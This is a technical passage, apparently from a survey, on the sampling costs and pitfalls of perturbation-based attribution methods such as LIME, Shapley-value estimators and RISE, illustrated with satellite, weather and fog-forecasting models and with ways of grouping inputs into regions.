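A shape detector shows why finer regions can make LIME fail completely. If the model needs most of an object to be visible and every mask hides about half of it, nearly all the outputs are close to zero, which leaves the surrogate little variation to fit. This is an extreme case, since most image networks can recognise an object with some parts missing.

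### What the convergence theorem guarantees

Garreau and Mardaoui also proved that LIME's coefficients settle down as the number of masks grows. Let *M* be the largest possible size of the output, *ε* the allowed error over all coefficients together, *η* the allowed chance of exceeding it, and *ν* the kernel width, a setting that controls how fast the weights fall with distance. Leaving out constant factors, it is enough to have:

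*n* ≥ max(*M*, *M*²) × *ε*⁻² × *d*⁷ × e^(4/*ν*²) × log(8*d*/*η*)

Doubling the number of regions multiplies *d*⁷ by 128. At the default *ν* of 0.25, the exponential factor alone is about 6 × 10²⁷, which is more masks than anyone could run.

The theorem gives a sufficient number of masks, which may be far more than necessary because the proof has to cover every bounded model and combines several worst-case estimates. In the digit experiment, 1,000 masks gave coefficients close to the predicted ones. Garreau and Mardaoui call the guarantee "quite poor" for large *d* or small *ν*.

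The standard error formula suggests how loose the bound is. The squared errors of *d* coefficients add up to about 4*s*²*d*/*n*, so for a fixed *ε* and *s*, the number of masks needed grows in proportion to *d*, not *d*⁷. The earlier estimate contains a square because smaller effects also require a smaller *ε*. The theorem shows that LIME converges, but it is no evidence that LIME needs *d*⁷ masks in practice.

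Garreau and Mardaoui found that, for models that respond smoothly to their input, LIME's coefficients resemble Integrated Gradients scores summed over each superpixel. An analyst with access to gradients might therefore get a similar map with far fewer passes through the model.

### Why the samples stop being local

The "local" in LIME's name refers to inputs close to the original, but random masks rarely produce such inputs when there are many regions. With 200 regions and a 50% chance of hiding each, a mask hides 100 regions on average, and about 95% of masks hide between 86 and 114. The chance that a mask hides ten or fewer is about 10⁻⁴⁴. With only ten regions, about one mask in a hundred hides at most one.

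LIME then measures what a region contributes when about half of the rest of the input is missing. That can be useful, as the two-pixel example shows, but it may differ from what the region contributes to the actual prediction.

Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2024) tested the consequences on 150 photographs from ImageNet, a standard image collection, in *Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations*. They divided each photograph into 50, 100, 150 and 200 superpixels and ran LIME ten times for each, with 1,000 masks per run. They measured what share of the range from zero to the original score the outputs covered, and how much the coefficients varied relative to their average.

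For a photograph that the network classified as a hyena with 99.46% probability, both measures fell as the number of superpixels rose. With 50 superpixels, the map highlighted a distinct part of the image. With 200, the outputs were nearly all alike and the coefficients were small and almost uniform. Some of the 150 photographs had the same problem, while others gave sensible maps even with ordinary sampling. The baseline also affected how much the outputs varied. For a photograph of a bird, filling superpixels with their average colour left most outputs near the original score, while filling them with black spread the outputs over the whole range.

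Their remedy, stratified sampling, first draws a probability between 0 and 1 for each mask and then keeps each region with that probability. Every number of visible regions, from none to all, becomes equally likely. This is close to what Ribeiro and colleagues described in 2016, since they also drew the number of visible regions uniformly. Rashid and colleagues then multiply each weight by a correction, so that the fit still aims at the same answer as ordinary sampling:

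correction = (*d* + 1) × (number of possible masks with that many visible regions) / 2^*d*

With stratified sampling, the outputs covered much more of the range, the coefficients varied more, and the surrogate explained more of the variance on average. For the hyena photograph, the maps averaged over ten runs highlighted the same spot at all four superpixel counts.

However, the correction limits how much stratified sampling can help. With 200 regions, the correction weight is about 11 for a mask that hides exactly half of them and about 10⁻⁵⁸ for one that hides none, so masks close to the original have practically no influence on the fit. Because the weights are so unequal, 1,000 stratified masks carry about as much information as 125 equally weighted ones, which is fewer than the 200 regions. Some of the greater variation between coefficients could therefore be noise, although the consistent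 hyena maps suggest that not all of it is. Rashid and colleagues leave a version of LIME that better accounts for closeness to the original for future work.

### Weights that vanish

LIME is supposed to favour nearby samples through its weights. Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, showed that the weights can make matters worse. They measured the distance between a mask and the intact image as Euclidean distance, whose square is simply the number of hidden regions, *h*. The weight is then:

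*π* = e^(−*h*/*σ*²)

Here *σ* is the kernel width. At *σ* = 0.25, the weight is e^(−16*h*). With 20 regions, a mask that hides half of them has a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰. A mask that hides one region has a weight of about 10⁻⁷, and only about one mask in 50,000 hides one region or none. With 200 regions, a typical weight is so small that ordinary computer arithmetic rounds it to zero.

LIME minimises the sum of the prediction errors and a penalty, but these weights multiply only the errors. The errors then hardly count, so the penalty pushes all the coefficients towards zero. What remains depends on which masks were randomly drawn. Dropping the penalty helped only a little, partly because each additional hidden region divides the weight by about nine million, so the few masks that hide the fewest regions determine almost the entire fit.

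Tan and colleagues tested this on 100 ImageNet photographs, repeating each explanation with ten random seeds. They compared the 20 highest-scoring superpixels using the Jaccard index, which divides the number of superpixels two lists share by the number that appear in either. At *σ* = 0.25, LIME's index was about 0.4 even with more than 2,000 masks, so two runs shared about 11 of their top 20. In one example, the index was still below 0.4 with 16,384 masks.

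Their alternative, GLIME-Binomial, builds the weights into the sampling. It keeps each region with probability 1/(1 + e^(−1/*σ*²)) and weights all the masks equally. With unlimited masks, it gives the same answer as LIME. Tan and colleagues proved that a number of masks proportional to *d*⁹ × 2^(8*d*) is enough for LIME and one proportional to *d*⁵ is enough for GLIME-Binomial, ignoring factors that depend on *σ* and the desired accuracy. As with Garreau and Mardaoui's result, fewer masks might also be enough, so these bounds do not prove that LIME needs exponentially more masks than GLIME-Binomial. In the experiments, GLIME-Binomial gave stable results with 200 to 400 masks at *σ* = 0.25.

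That stability may arise because the masks hide almost nothing. At *σ* = 0.25, the formula hides each region with a probability of about one in nine million, so a thousand masks over 100 regions would have only about a 1% chance of hiding anything. Nearly every run would use only copies of the intact image, and the results would agree without containing any information about the regions. The stability scores are consistent with this. With 1,024 masks, the index was 0.998 at *σ* = 0.25 but 0.772 at *σ* = 0.5, where the formula hides about 2% of the regions.

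Another version, GLIME-Gauss, adds a little random noise to the image instead of hiding regions, so it needs no baseline and its samples stay close to the original. Its index was between about 0.86 and 0.91 at every kernel width tested. But it measures how the model responds to small changes in the input, not to a missing region.

### Which distance the software uses

The collapse of the weights depends on the Euclidean distance. Tan and colleagues chose it explicitly, following the recommendation for images in the 2016 paper. The common image software uses cosine distance by default, which depends only on the share of regions that a mask hides. If that share is *t*, the distance is 1 − √(1 − *t*), and Garreau and Mardaoui give the weight as:

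*π* = exp(−(1 − √(1 − *t*))² / (2*ν*²))

When *ν* = 0.25, a mask that hides half the regions has a weight of about 0.5, whether there are 20 regions or 20,000. With 1,000 such masks and 100 regions, a penalty of *λ* = 1 then shrinks the coefficients by only about 1%. The finding that regularisation dominates the fit therefore does not apply to the software's default settings.

Cosine weights do little to make LIME local, though. With 200 regions, 95% of the masks have weights between about 0.39 and 0.62, so they count almost equally in the fit. These weights don't vanish, but about half of each sample is still hidden.

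Other software has different defaults. DEEL's Xplique library uses 150 masks, Euclidean distance and a kernel width of 45. According to its documentation, the width has to change with input size, or all the weights will be close to zero. DIANNA's *lime_image* uses 5,000 masks and a width of 25. With cosine distance, the default in DIANNA's *lime_timeseries*, a width of 25 would make all the weights nearly equal to one. An analyst who moves from photographs to satellite series without checking these settings could get a meaningless map even with enough model runs.

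Even when masks have nearly equal weights, repeated runs differ. At *σ* = 5, GLIME-Binomial hides each region with a probability of 49%, so it is almost the same as ordinary LIME with equal weights. Its index rose from 0.49 with 128 masks to 0.66 with 1,024. Two runs with 1,024 masks shared about 16 of their top 20 superpixels. Repeating an explanation with several seeds reveals this variation, but each repetition needs a full set of model runs. Tan and colleagues mention an earlier method, S-LIME, that uses statistical tests to decide how many masks a stable explanation needs, but it takes much more computing time.

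More masks cannot remove the dependence on the baseline used to fill hidden superpixels. Tan and colleagues compared six fillings: five solid colours and the superpixel's own average. The index for the highest-scoring superpixel stayed below 0.7 even with more than 2,000 masks. In their 2026 survey, Sarpong and Commey treat the choice of perturbations as part of what defines an attribution, and ask researchers to report it along with the map. For LIME, that means reporting at least the regions, the filling, the probability of hiding a region, the distance measure, the kernel width and the number of masks.

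## Shapley values and random masks: what better sampling can and cannot save

LIME's attributions depend on how the analyst draws and weights the masks, and the method gives little reason to prefer one setting over another. Shapley values fix the weights in advance. Lloyd Shapley introduced them in game theory in the early 1950s to divide a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are the regions, and the winnings are the model's output for the intact input minus its output with every region hidden.

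Let *v*(*S*) be the output when only the regions in the set *S* are visible. The Shapley value of region *i* is:

*φ*ᵢ = sum over all sets *S* without *i* of [*v*(*S* plus *i*) − *v*(*S*)] / [*d* × C(*d* − 1, |*S*|)]

|*S*| is the number of regions in the set, and C(*d* − 1, |*S*|) is the number of sets of that size that the other regions can form. The first bracket is the change in the output when region *i* joins the set, and the division gives every set size the same total weight. One can get the same number by revealing the regions one at a time in a random order, noting how much the output changes when region *i* appears, and averaging over all possible orders.

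Mayer and Wüthrich (2025), in *Shapley Values*, list the four conditions behind the formula. The attributions must add up to the total change, interchangeable regions must get equal attributions, a region that never changes the output must get zero, and when two models are added together, each region's attribution must be the sum of its attributions in the two models. Shapley proved that only one way of dividing the change among the regions meets all four conditions.

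The conditions do not specify which baseline to use. Sarpong and Commey point out that drawing replacement values to fit the visible regions gives different Shapley values from drawing them independently of those regions, unless the inputs are statistically independent.

### Three regions, eight runs

In the earlier example, either of the two bright pixels, A and B, is enough for the model to report a diagonal. We can add a third region, C, that raises the score by 0.10 whatever else is visible.

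| Visible regions | Output |
|---|---|
| None | 0.20 |
| C | 0.30 |
| A, or B, or both | 0.80 |
| C with A, or with B, or with both | 0.90 |

Region A adds 0.60 when it joins the empty set or C alone, and nothing when B is already visible. The formula weights the empty set and {B, C} by 1/3 each, and {B} and {C} by 1/6 each. A's Shapley value is therefore 0.60/3 + 0.60/6 = 0.30. B also gets 0.30 and C gets 0.10, so the three values add up to the full change of 0.70.

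LIME with equal weights gives the same three numbers here, but the two methods give different results when the model needs many regions together. If the shape in the earlier detector covers ten superpixels, each one gets a LIME coefficient of about 0.002 but a Shapley value of 0.1, an equal share of the output.

The exact calculation needs the output for every possible set of regions, and *d* regions form 2^*d* sets. At the estimated 0.7 seconds per run on the satellite network, 16 regions would take about 13 hours, 20 regions eight and a half days, and 30 regions 24 years.

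### Estimating from random orders

Permutation sampling averages over a few random orders instead of all of them. Each order takes about *d* runs and gives one measurement for every region. With *n* orders, the standard error is the standard deviation of a region's contributions divided by √*n*. In the example, A contributes 0.60 in half of the orders and nothing in the rest, so the standard deviation is 0.30 and 100 orders give a standard error of 0.03.

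For a region's estimated effect to be *k* standard errors from zero, the analyst needs *k*² × (spread/effect)² orders. If the spread is about as large as the effect, three standard errors take nine orders, or 9*d* runs. For the minicube's 42,048 patches, those runs would take three days.

The spread can be much larger than the effect. Suppose that in every order a single region changes the model's output from "no" to "yes", and that every region is equally likely to do so. Each region then contributes the whole change *D* in one out of *d* orders and nothing in the others. Its effect is *D*/*d* but its spread is about *D*/√*d*, so the analyst needs *k*²*d* orders and *k*²*d*² runs. The same 42,048 patches would take about 350 years. As with LIME, the number of runs grows between linearly and quadratically with *d*, depending on the model.

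Shapley sampling can still need far fewer runs than LIME. For a shape detector that needs 20 superpixels out of 200, about 180 orders, or 36,000 runs, are enough, whereas LIME needs about 9.4 million.

### Kernel SHAP

Permutation sampling compares each run only with the runs next to it in the order. Kernel SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, uses every run to estimate all the regions at once. SHAP stands for "Shapley additive explanations". The method relies on a result from the 1980s that Shapley values are the solution of a linear regression over all the masks. A mask with *s* visible regions has the weight:

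weight = (*d* − 1) / [C(*d*, *s*) × *s* × (*d* − *s*)]

The attributions must also add up to the total change. Kernel SHAP draws masks with probabilities proportional to these weights and fits the regression to the sample. It is therefore a version of LIME with prescribed weights, which favour masks that hide very few or very many regions. With 200 regions, about a quarter of its masks hide ten regions or fewer, compared with about one in 10⁴⁴ for ordinary LIME.

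The SHAP library's default is usually quoted as 2,048 masks plus two per region. That makes 2,448 masks for 200 regions, or about 12 per region, but 86,144 masks for 42,048 patches, or barely more than two per patch. Computing those 86,144 masks would take about 17 hours. The default therefore gives noisier attributions as the map gets finer.

Mayer and Wüthrich found that Kernel SHAP gave more precise values per model run than random orders on an artificial model with ten inputs. One random order was more precise than one Kernel SHAP mask, but it took about ten times as many runs. Random orders have an advantage for large maps, however. If the model adds up independent contributions from separate areas, a single order gives each area its correct total, although it may divide that total wrongly within the area. Kernel SHAP's estimates lack this property.

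### Running each mask with its opposite

The simplest improvement is paired sampling. For each mask, the analyst also runs its complement, which shows exactly the regions the first mask hid. Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, found that this cut the error by a factor of about four or more at every sample size they tested.

In *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026) proved why pairing each mask with its complement helps. The model's output for any mask is the sum of two parts: the average of the outputs for the mask and its complement, and half the difference between them. The first part is the same for both masks, so, averaged over all masks, it is the same whether a region is present or absent. It therefore has no effect on the Shapley values, but without pairing it adds noise to the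 regression. Pairing removes this noise, but two paired runs carry less independent information than two separate ones, so an improvement is not guaranteed.

Mayer and Wüthrich proved that if regions interact only in pairs, averaging the contributions from one order and its reverse gives the exact Shapley values. In the three-region example, revealing A, B and C in that order gives them contributions of 0.60, 0 and 0.10, while the reverse order gives them 0, 0.60 and 0.10, so their averages are 0.30, 0.30 and 0.10. For the minicube's patches, this would take 84,096 runs, or about 16 hours, compared with 884 million runs to test every pair separately. Each patch would get its correct share, although the analyst would not learn which patches interact. To check whether the model meets the condition, the analyst can repeat the calculation with another order and see whether the answer changes.

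### A guarantee at roughly *d* log *d*

Musco and Witter's method, Leverage SHAP, changes Kernel SHAP's sampling so that every number of visible regions from 1 to *d* − 1 is equally likely. Stratified LIME draws its masks in nearly the same way, but its correction weights are extremely unequal. With 200 regions, the largest weight in Leverage SHAP is only about 50 times the smallest.

With this change, they could prove how many masks are enough. Let *δ* be the allowed chance of failure and *ε* the allowed error. Leaving out constant factors, the method needs on average:

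*n* = *d* × log(*d*/*δ*) + *d*/(*εδ*)

With probability 1 − *δ*, the sum of the squared errors is then at most *εγ* times the sum of the squared Shapley values. The factor *γ* measures the part of the output that a sum of the regions' contributions cannot explain, relative to the part that it can.

For fixed *ε* and *γ*, the number of masks grows almost in proportion to the number of regions, *d*. This is much slower than the *d*⁷ growth in the theorem for LIME, but *γ* may depend on how finely the analyst divides the input. If the unexplained part stays the same size while each region's effect shrinks, *γ* grows roughly in proportion to *d*. Keeping the same relative error then takes about *d*² masks again.

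Choosing masks more cleverly can also bring little further improvement. Musco and Witter note that even the best sampling scheme for fitting a linear model needs a number of samples proportional to *d*/*ε* in the worst case. A better scheme could remove the logarithm, which is about 15 for five million regions, but not the dependence on *d*.

Leverage SHAP was tested on eight tabular datasets. The hardest dataset, on crime in American communities, had 101 features. With ten masks per feature, the typical error of Leverage SHAP was about 10% of the overall size of the attributions, compared with 13% for the SHAP library's optimised Kernel SHAP and 30% for the plain version.

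### Estimators from 2026

Fumagalli and colleagues used their result about pairs to build another estimator, OddSHAP. It first fits a set of decision trees to the sampled outputs to find the groups of features that interact most strongly, then runs a regression that includes those interactions but leaves out the ones that cancel. Their largest test also had 101 features, and they tried up to 20,000 masks. On the crime data with 11,126 masks, OddSHAP's mean squared error was 0.13, compared with 0.75 for Leverage SHAP and 2.7 for permutation sampling.

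The largest image problem in that study was much smaller, a photograph divided into 16 squares. With 1,705 masks, OddSHAP's mean squared error was 0.000013, about a third of Leverage SHAP's. The image tests were small because measuring an estimator's error requires the exact Shapley values, and for a neural network that means running all 2^*d* masks. The larger tests used decision trees, which have a fast exact algorithm. Fumagalli and colleagues found that interactions among five or more features were negligible in the tree models but strong in the neural networks, so the tree results may understate the errors for a weather or video model.

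Both methods choose their masks before seeing any results, whereas *ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) chooses them as results come in. It fits a statistical model to the outputs so far and picks the next pair of masks that should most reduce the uncertainty about the Shapley values. The paper tests this on 15 problems with 13 to 111 regions or features, using up to 8,192 masks. Averaged over the problems, ShapleyOG had the lowest error of the seven estimators at every number of masks tested, and it sometimes matched OddSHAP with half as many masks.

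Choosing the masks also takes time, about a quarter of an hour for 8,192 masks on the larger problems, so the method is worthwhile when one run of the model takes a tenth of a second or more, as it easily does for the satellite network. Rundel and colleagues also tested the method's speed on a problem with 1,024 features, but they leave open whether its advantage persists for much larger ones. On the minicube's patches, its starting set alone would need 84,098 runs, ten times the largest budget they tested.

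### What near-linear growth means for millions of regions

The estimators differ mainly in how many masks they need per region. The table applies three mask-to-region ratios to the satellite network at 0.7 seconds per run. Two masks per region are enough if regions interact only in pairs, ten gave the 10% error on the crime data, and most of the OddSHAP comparisons used 100.

| Regions | 2 masks per region | 10 masks per region | 100 masks per region |
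|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 5 minutes | 23 minutes | 3.9 hours |
| 4,672 (patches, all channels together) | 1.8 hours | 9 hours | 3.8 days |
| 42,048 (patches, one channel at a time) | 16 hours | 3.4 days | 34 days |
| 4,784,128 (every pixel and date) | 78 days | 1.1 years | 11 years |

Better sampling makes Shapley values feasible for hundreds or thousands of regions, where the exact formula would take longer than the age of the universe. Scoring every pixel and date separately would still take a year of computing, compared with about 39 days for occlusion. The regression also becomes slow at that size. Solving it directly for Leverage SHAP takes about *n* × *d*² operations for *n* masks and *d* regions. With ten masks per region, that would take more than three years at ten trillion operations a second. The computing time for OddSHAP's regression grows with the cube of the number of masks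 unless the analyst caps the number of interactions.

Analysts can also reduce the computation with methods that go beyond choosing better masks, such as hierarchical methods that split only the important groups of regions and networks that learn to predict Shapley values.

If the model has a convenient structure, the analyst may not need to sample at all. Mohammadi, Reznikov and colleagues (2026), in *QuadraSHAP*, consider models whose output is a product of one factor per feature, or a sum of such products. Let *u*ⱼ be the factor for feature *j* when it is present, and let an absent feature contribute a factor of 1. The Shapley value is then a single integral:

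*φ*ᵢ = (*u*ᵢ − 1) × integral from 0 to 1 of [product over all other *j* of (1 − *t* + *t* · *u*ⱼ)] d*t*

Here *t* is the probability that each of the other features is present. Because the factors are independent, the average of their product is the product of their averages, so there is no need to enumerate the sets. For example, with factors of 2 and 3, the Shapley values are 2 and 3, which add up to 5, the total change from 1 to 6.

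The integrand is a polynomial, so evaluating it at *d*/2 well-chosen points gives the exact answer. Mohammadi and colleagues explained a survival model with 396,065 features for brain tumour patients in 311 seconds on one graphics processor. Allowing an error of one millionth reduced this to 0.36 seconds, because about 50 points were enough. But a deep network for satellite images or weather does not normally split into such products, so these times are little evidence of how quickly it could be explained.

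### RISE averages instead of fitting

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) also runs the model on randomly masked images, but it skips the regression. It starts with a coarse grid, usually 7 by 7 cells for a photograph, and keeps each cell with a probability of one half. It then enlarges the grid to slightly more than the size of the image, blending smoothly between cells, and crops it at a random offset so that the cell boundaries don't always fall in the same place. Multiplying the image by this mask darkens the hidden parts gradually, which avoids sharp edges that might distort the network's output.

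A pixel's attribution is the average output over the masks, weighted by how visible the pixel was:

attribution = [sum over masks of output × visibility of the pixel] / (*N* × average visibility)

*N* is the number of masks. Pixels that tend to be visible when the output is high get high scores. The map has a value for every pixel, but the 49 cells and the smoothing limit its detail.

Petsiuk and colleagues ran RISE with 4,000 masks on one network and 8,000 on another. In deletion tests on the second network, RISE scored 0.108, LIME 0.122 and a sliding patch 0.142 (lower is better). The comparison favours RISE somewhat, since LIME had only 1,000 masks and the sliding patch needs only 441 positions. Similar mask counts remain common. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) uses 4,000 masks on an 8-by-8 grid, and *Explainable Artificial Intelligence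 (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) describes thousands of masks as typical.

### How many masks the averaging needs

We assume the model is additive and each of the *d* cells contributes *D*/*d*. Ignoring the smoothing, we estimate a cell's effect as the average output with the cell visible minus the average with it hidden.

The other cells switch on and off at random in every mask. Each one adds a variance of (*D*/*d*)²/4, so together they add about *D*²/(4*d*). Each of the two averages covers *N*/2 masks, and the variance of their difference is four times the output variance divided by *N*, or *D*²/(*dN*). The standard error is therefore *D*/√(*dN*). For the effect *D*/*d* to be *k* standard errors, the analyst needs:

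*N* = *k*²*d*

With *k* = 3, this is 441 masks for 49 cells and 5,832 for 648 cells. LIME would need only *d* + 1 masks for the same additive model, because its regression accounts for which cells were visible in each mask, whereas averaging leaves their effects in as noise.

The published RISE formula has another source of noise because it divides by a pixel's expected visibility instead of its actual visibility in the sample. A cell that happens to be visible in 2,030 of 4,000 masks scores about 3% higher than one visible in 1,970, even if neither affects the output. If the additive model's output is zero with everything hidden, this noise raises the number of masks needed to about *k*²*d*².

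The problem would be worse for weather forecasts, because a temperature forecast is a few hundred kelvin and hiding part of the input may change it by less than one. A 3% error in the visibility count would then amount to several kelvin, which is larger than the effect being measured.

### The Aurora test

Koprolin and colleagues avoided this problem when they adapted RISE to Aurora. They subtracted the average forecast from each forecast and the average mask from each mask before combining the two. This amounts to comparing forecasts made with part of the input visible and with it hidden, as in the derivation above.

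Their masks used the 648 cells of the 18-by-36 grid described earlier. They masked one variable at a time, at all pressure levels together, so the map cannot show which altitude mattered. They changed only the later of Aurora's two input times, so the model still had the complete atmospheric state from six hours earlier. They replaced the hidden parts with a blurred version of the same field. In their diagnostic settings, the blur was 2.5 degrees wide, much narrower than the ten-degree cells, so hiding a cell probably removed its finer detail but left the broad weather pattern.

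They tested how repeatable the maps were by drawing two independent sets of masks and comparing the resulting maps at 32, 64, 128, 256, 512 and 1,024 masks. The average correlation between the two maps rose from about 0.06 at 32 masks to 0.68 at 1,024. They also report a "self-correlation" that rises from 0.30 to 1.00. This appears to compare each map with the final map from the same set. If so, it would reach 1.00 whether or not the map had converged.

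The first result is close to what the additive model predicts. Two independent maps share the real effects but not the noise, so their correlation is the variance of the real effects divided by the total variance. If positive and negative effects roughly balance, the noise variance is *d*/*N* times that of the real effects, which gives:

correlation = *N* / (*N* + *d*)

For 648 cells, the formula predicts 0.05 at 32 masks and 0.61 at 1,024. With 480 in place of 648, it matches both measured values, perhaps because the smooth masks make neighbouring cells overlap. It also predicts the self-correlation of 0.30 at 32 masks.

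At 32 masks, about 94% of the variation in the map is noise. At 1,024 masks, noise still accounts for about a third, and the typical cell's effect is about 1.5 standard errors. A cell's effect must be about twice the typical size to stand out from the noise at three standard errors.

Such a map can support a statement about the strongest areas, for example that the forecast depends mainly on air to the south-west of the target. Koprolin and colleagues used RISE this way in their Zurich example, when they compared it with Integrated Gradients and found that both highlighted similar regions. Such a map is not repeatable enough to rank neighbouring cells, or to support a claim that a weak patch on another continent influences the forecast. Before making that claim, an analyst should at least check that the patch appears with a second set of masks.

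A correlation of 0.9 would take about 4,300 forecasts per variable according to the fitted formula, or 21,600 for five variables. But fewer forecasts may be enough if Aurora's response to these masks is nearly additive, as the match suggests. Much of the noise would then come from the other cells, and a joint regression on the 1,024 forecasts already made could remove it. Koprolin and colleagues did not test this.

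Regression would not help much with a finer grid, because it needs more forecasts than there are cells. A grid of five-degree cells would have 2,592 of them, and RISE would need about 17,000 forecasts per variable to reach a correlation of 0.9. To score each of the 1,038,240 points on the 0.25-degree grid separately, RISE would need about 7 million forecasts per variable, and regression would need more than a million even if the model were perfectly additive.

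## Grouping pixels, time steps and variables into regions

Every method described so far needs more model runs as the number of regions grows, so one way to save runs is to use fewer, larger regions. Larger regions would often be better even if the number of runs didn't matter, because neighbouring pixels, successive dates and adjacent pressure levels carry nearly the same information, and hiding just one of them may hardly change the output.

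### Why single pixels score close to zero

Suppose a network estimates how green a field is from two satellite images taken five days apart. Cloud makes a field look less green, so the network uses the higher of the two readings. Both images read 0.60 and the baseline is 0.30. As with the two bright pixels earlier, hiding either image changes nothing, so both get a score of zero. If the analyst treats the pair as one region, hiding it lowers the output from 0.60 to 0.30, so the pair gets a score of 0.30. This takes one altered input instead of two.

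If the network instead averages the readings, hiding one image lowers the output to 0.45, so each image scores 0.15. With 100 near-identical images, each would score 0.003. This dilution is why LIME needs so many masks. A score of 0.003 can in principle be measured, whereas the first network's scores stay at zero however often the analyst repeats the test.

Some inputs can be calculated exactly from others. FogNet, a network that forecasts coastal fog in Texas a day ahead, takes 384 maps of 32 by 32 cells. The maps include air temperature, sea surface temperature and the difference between the two. If the analyst hides only the sea surface temperature, the network could in principle recover it from the other two.

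In *Aggregation strategies to improve XAI for geoscience models* (2023), Krell, Kamangir and colleagues used FogNet to study how grouping changes an explanation. They point out that a network learns patterns, so a cloud detector should not depend on a single grey pixel. A score near zero means that a cell does not matter in isolation, but the pattern it belongs to may still matter a great deal.

Krell and colleagues compared three groupings: five groups of physically related variables, the 384 separate maps, and patches within each map. The explanations disagreed so much that users could draw opposite conclusions about which inputs were influential. They recommend using several groupings and treating each as the answer to a different question. They also checked whether the summed scores of the smaller regions ranked the larger groups in the same order. In the greenness example, the two separate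 scores sum to zero while the pair scores 0.30, and a gap like this is a sign of redundancy.

Redundancy also means that networks can differ in which copy they learn to use. Suppose one network multiplies the first image's reading by 0.9 and the second's by 0.1, while another multiplies them by 0.2 and 0.8. The networks give the same output whenever the two images agree, but the individual images score 0.27 and 0.03 in the first network and 0.06 and 0.24 in the second. Grouped as a pair, the images score 0.30 in both networks.

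Krell, Mamalakis and colleagues tested this on artificial data in *The influence of correlated features on neural network attribution methods in geoscience* (2025). They generated 460-cell maps of sea surface temperature using the correlations between cells in real monthly data, then strengthened those correlations in steps. The target was a sum of nonlinear functions, one per cell, so they knew each cell's true contribution. They trained several networks on each version of the data and compared the attributions with the true contributions.

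Strong correlation could greatly increase the variation between attributions. The results suggest this was mainly because the networks had learned different functions. Scoring patches instead of single cells substantially reduced the variation. The study covered SHAP and two gradient-based methods, so the problem is not specific to perturbation methods. The team also tried LIME but excluded it because its scores had almost no agreement with the true contributions.

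The target in this benchmark has no interactions between cells, so a patch's true contribution is the sum of its cells' contributions. Patches may help less with a real forecasting model, where the effect of one cell can depend on the value of another.

### Blocks and supervoxels

Rectangular blocks are the simplest grouping. They have the same shape in every case, so an analyst can compare a block's score between two years or average it over many forecasts. But they can cut a field or a storm in half, and every pixel and date in a block gets the same score.

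One way to choose the size of the regions is to measure how far away the network uses information. Robin, Benson and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Spatio-Temporal Machine Learning Models through Input Perturbation*, did this for networks that forecast vegetation from satellite images. They selected some pixels, shuffled the neighbours at various distances and recorded how much the forecast error rose. One network, a ConvLSTM, which processes images in sequence, used neighbours only up to 50 metres (five pixels) away. Shuffling past images showed that it used the overall order of the series to follow the seasons, but was not sensitive to the local order of images beyond 15 days (three images).

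For such a network, the forecast for one pixel depends mainly on the 11 × 11 = 121 pixels around it. In a 128 × 128 image, an analyst explaining that forecast could leave out more than 99% of the positions. Leaving out distant positions does not work for a target averaged over the whole image. Shuffling also changes only the arrangement of the values, so a network that used the average of distant pixels would seem to ignore them.

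Supervoxels follow the content of a video more closely than a grid does. A common algorithm, SLIC, starts from evenly spaced centres and repeatedly assigns each pixel to the centre that is closest in colour, position and time. A supervoxel can therefore cover a moving arm over several frames without including much of the wall behind it. Gaya-Morey and colleagues consider supervoxels more intuitive than a grid because each region tends to contain a whole object or a uniformly coloured area. However, supervoxels differ from one video to the next, which makes scores harder to compare. An object can also share a supervoxel with a background of the same colour.

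### Time windows and whole variables

If the analyst only needs to know when something mattered, each region can cover the whole image for several consecutive time steps. WindowSHAP computes Shapley values for such windows. Fixed windows can split an event in two, and they do not show what about the event mattered. Mekonnen, Longo and Dondio (2024) scored events instead of windows in *Interpreting Black-Box Time Series Classifiers using Parameterised Event Primitives*. Their method finds rises, falls, peaks and troughs in a series, groups similar ones and fits a linear model to how often each kind occurs. They tested it only on series with a single variable.

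TimeSHAP, a method for networks that read a series step by step, saves runs by grouping old time steps. It moves a cut backwards from the most recent step and, at each position, computes the Shapley values of the recent part and the older part. Once the older part's value falls below a threshold, TimeSHAP treats that part as one region. Two regions take four model runs, but the runs with everything visible and everything hidden are the same for every cut. Moving the cut through all 292 dates of the satellite training period would therefore take at most 2 × 291 + 2 = 584 runs, or about seven minutes. However, old events with opposite effects can cancel. If a wet winter raised the forecast and a dry summer lowered it by the same amount, TimeSHAP could put both in the region it no longer examines.

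Whole variables are the coarsest grouping. *Cluster-Segregate-Perturb (CSP)* (Verma and Saha, 2024) used this grouping to study a ConvLSTM that forecasts vegetation across Europe from satellite images and weather. Verma and Saha sorted the training examples into groups with similar weather, then altered the weather variables within each group. The forecasts were most sensitive to precipitation, followed by temperature, while air pressure had little or no direct effect. The method assumes the variables are independent, which is doubtful for daily minimum, mean and maximum temperature.

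Verma and Saha also found a grouping that loses almost no information. Each satellite image is only 2.56 kilometres across, and the weather hardly varies over that distance. To group the examples, they replaced each weather map of 128 by 128 pixels with its average, which reduced 16,384 numbers per time step to one. The same reasoning applies to the minicubes in the October 2024 satellite study, where the software copies each weather series to every pixel. Hiding all the copies together takes less computation and is more informative than hiding them one by one.

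The table compares groupings of the nine satellite channels in a minicube with 292 dates. The analyst hides one region at a time, and each run takes an estimated 0.7 seconds.

| Region | Regions | Time | What the scores cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 × 16 pixels, 4 dates, all channels | 4,672 | 55 minutes | Which channel, and details within a block |
| 4 dates, whole image, all channels | 73 | 51 seconds | Where, and which channel |
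| 16 × 16 pixels, all dates and channels | 64 | 45 seconds | When, and which channel |
| One channel, whole image, all dates | 9 | 6 seconds | Where and when |

### Scoring space and time separately

The second and third groupings in the table together take 73 + 64 = 137 runs, or about a minute and a half, compared with 55 minutes for the blocks. Scoring *S* places and *T* periods separately takes only *S* + *T* runs, while scoring every combination of them takes *S* × *T*. The saving grows as the regions get smaller. Scoring each of the 16,384 pixels and 292 dates separately would take 16,676 runs, or a little over three hours, whereas scoring every combination of pixel and date would take 39 days.

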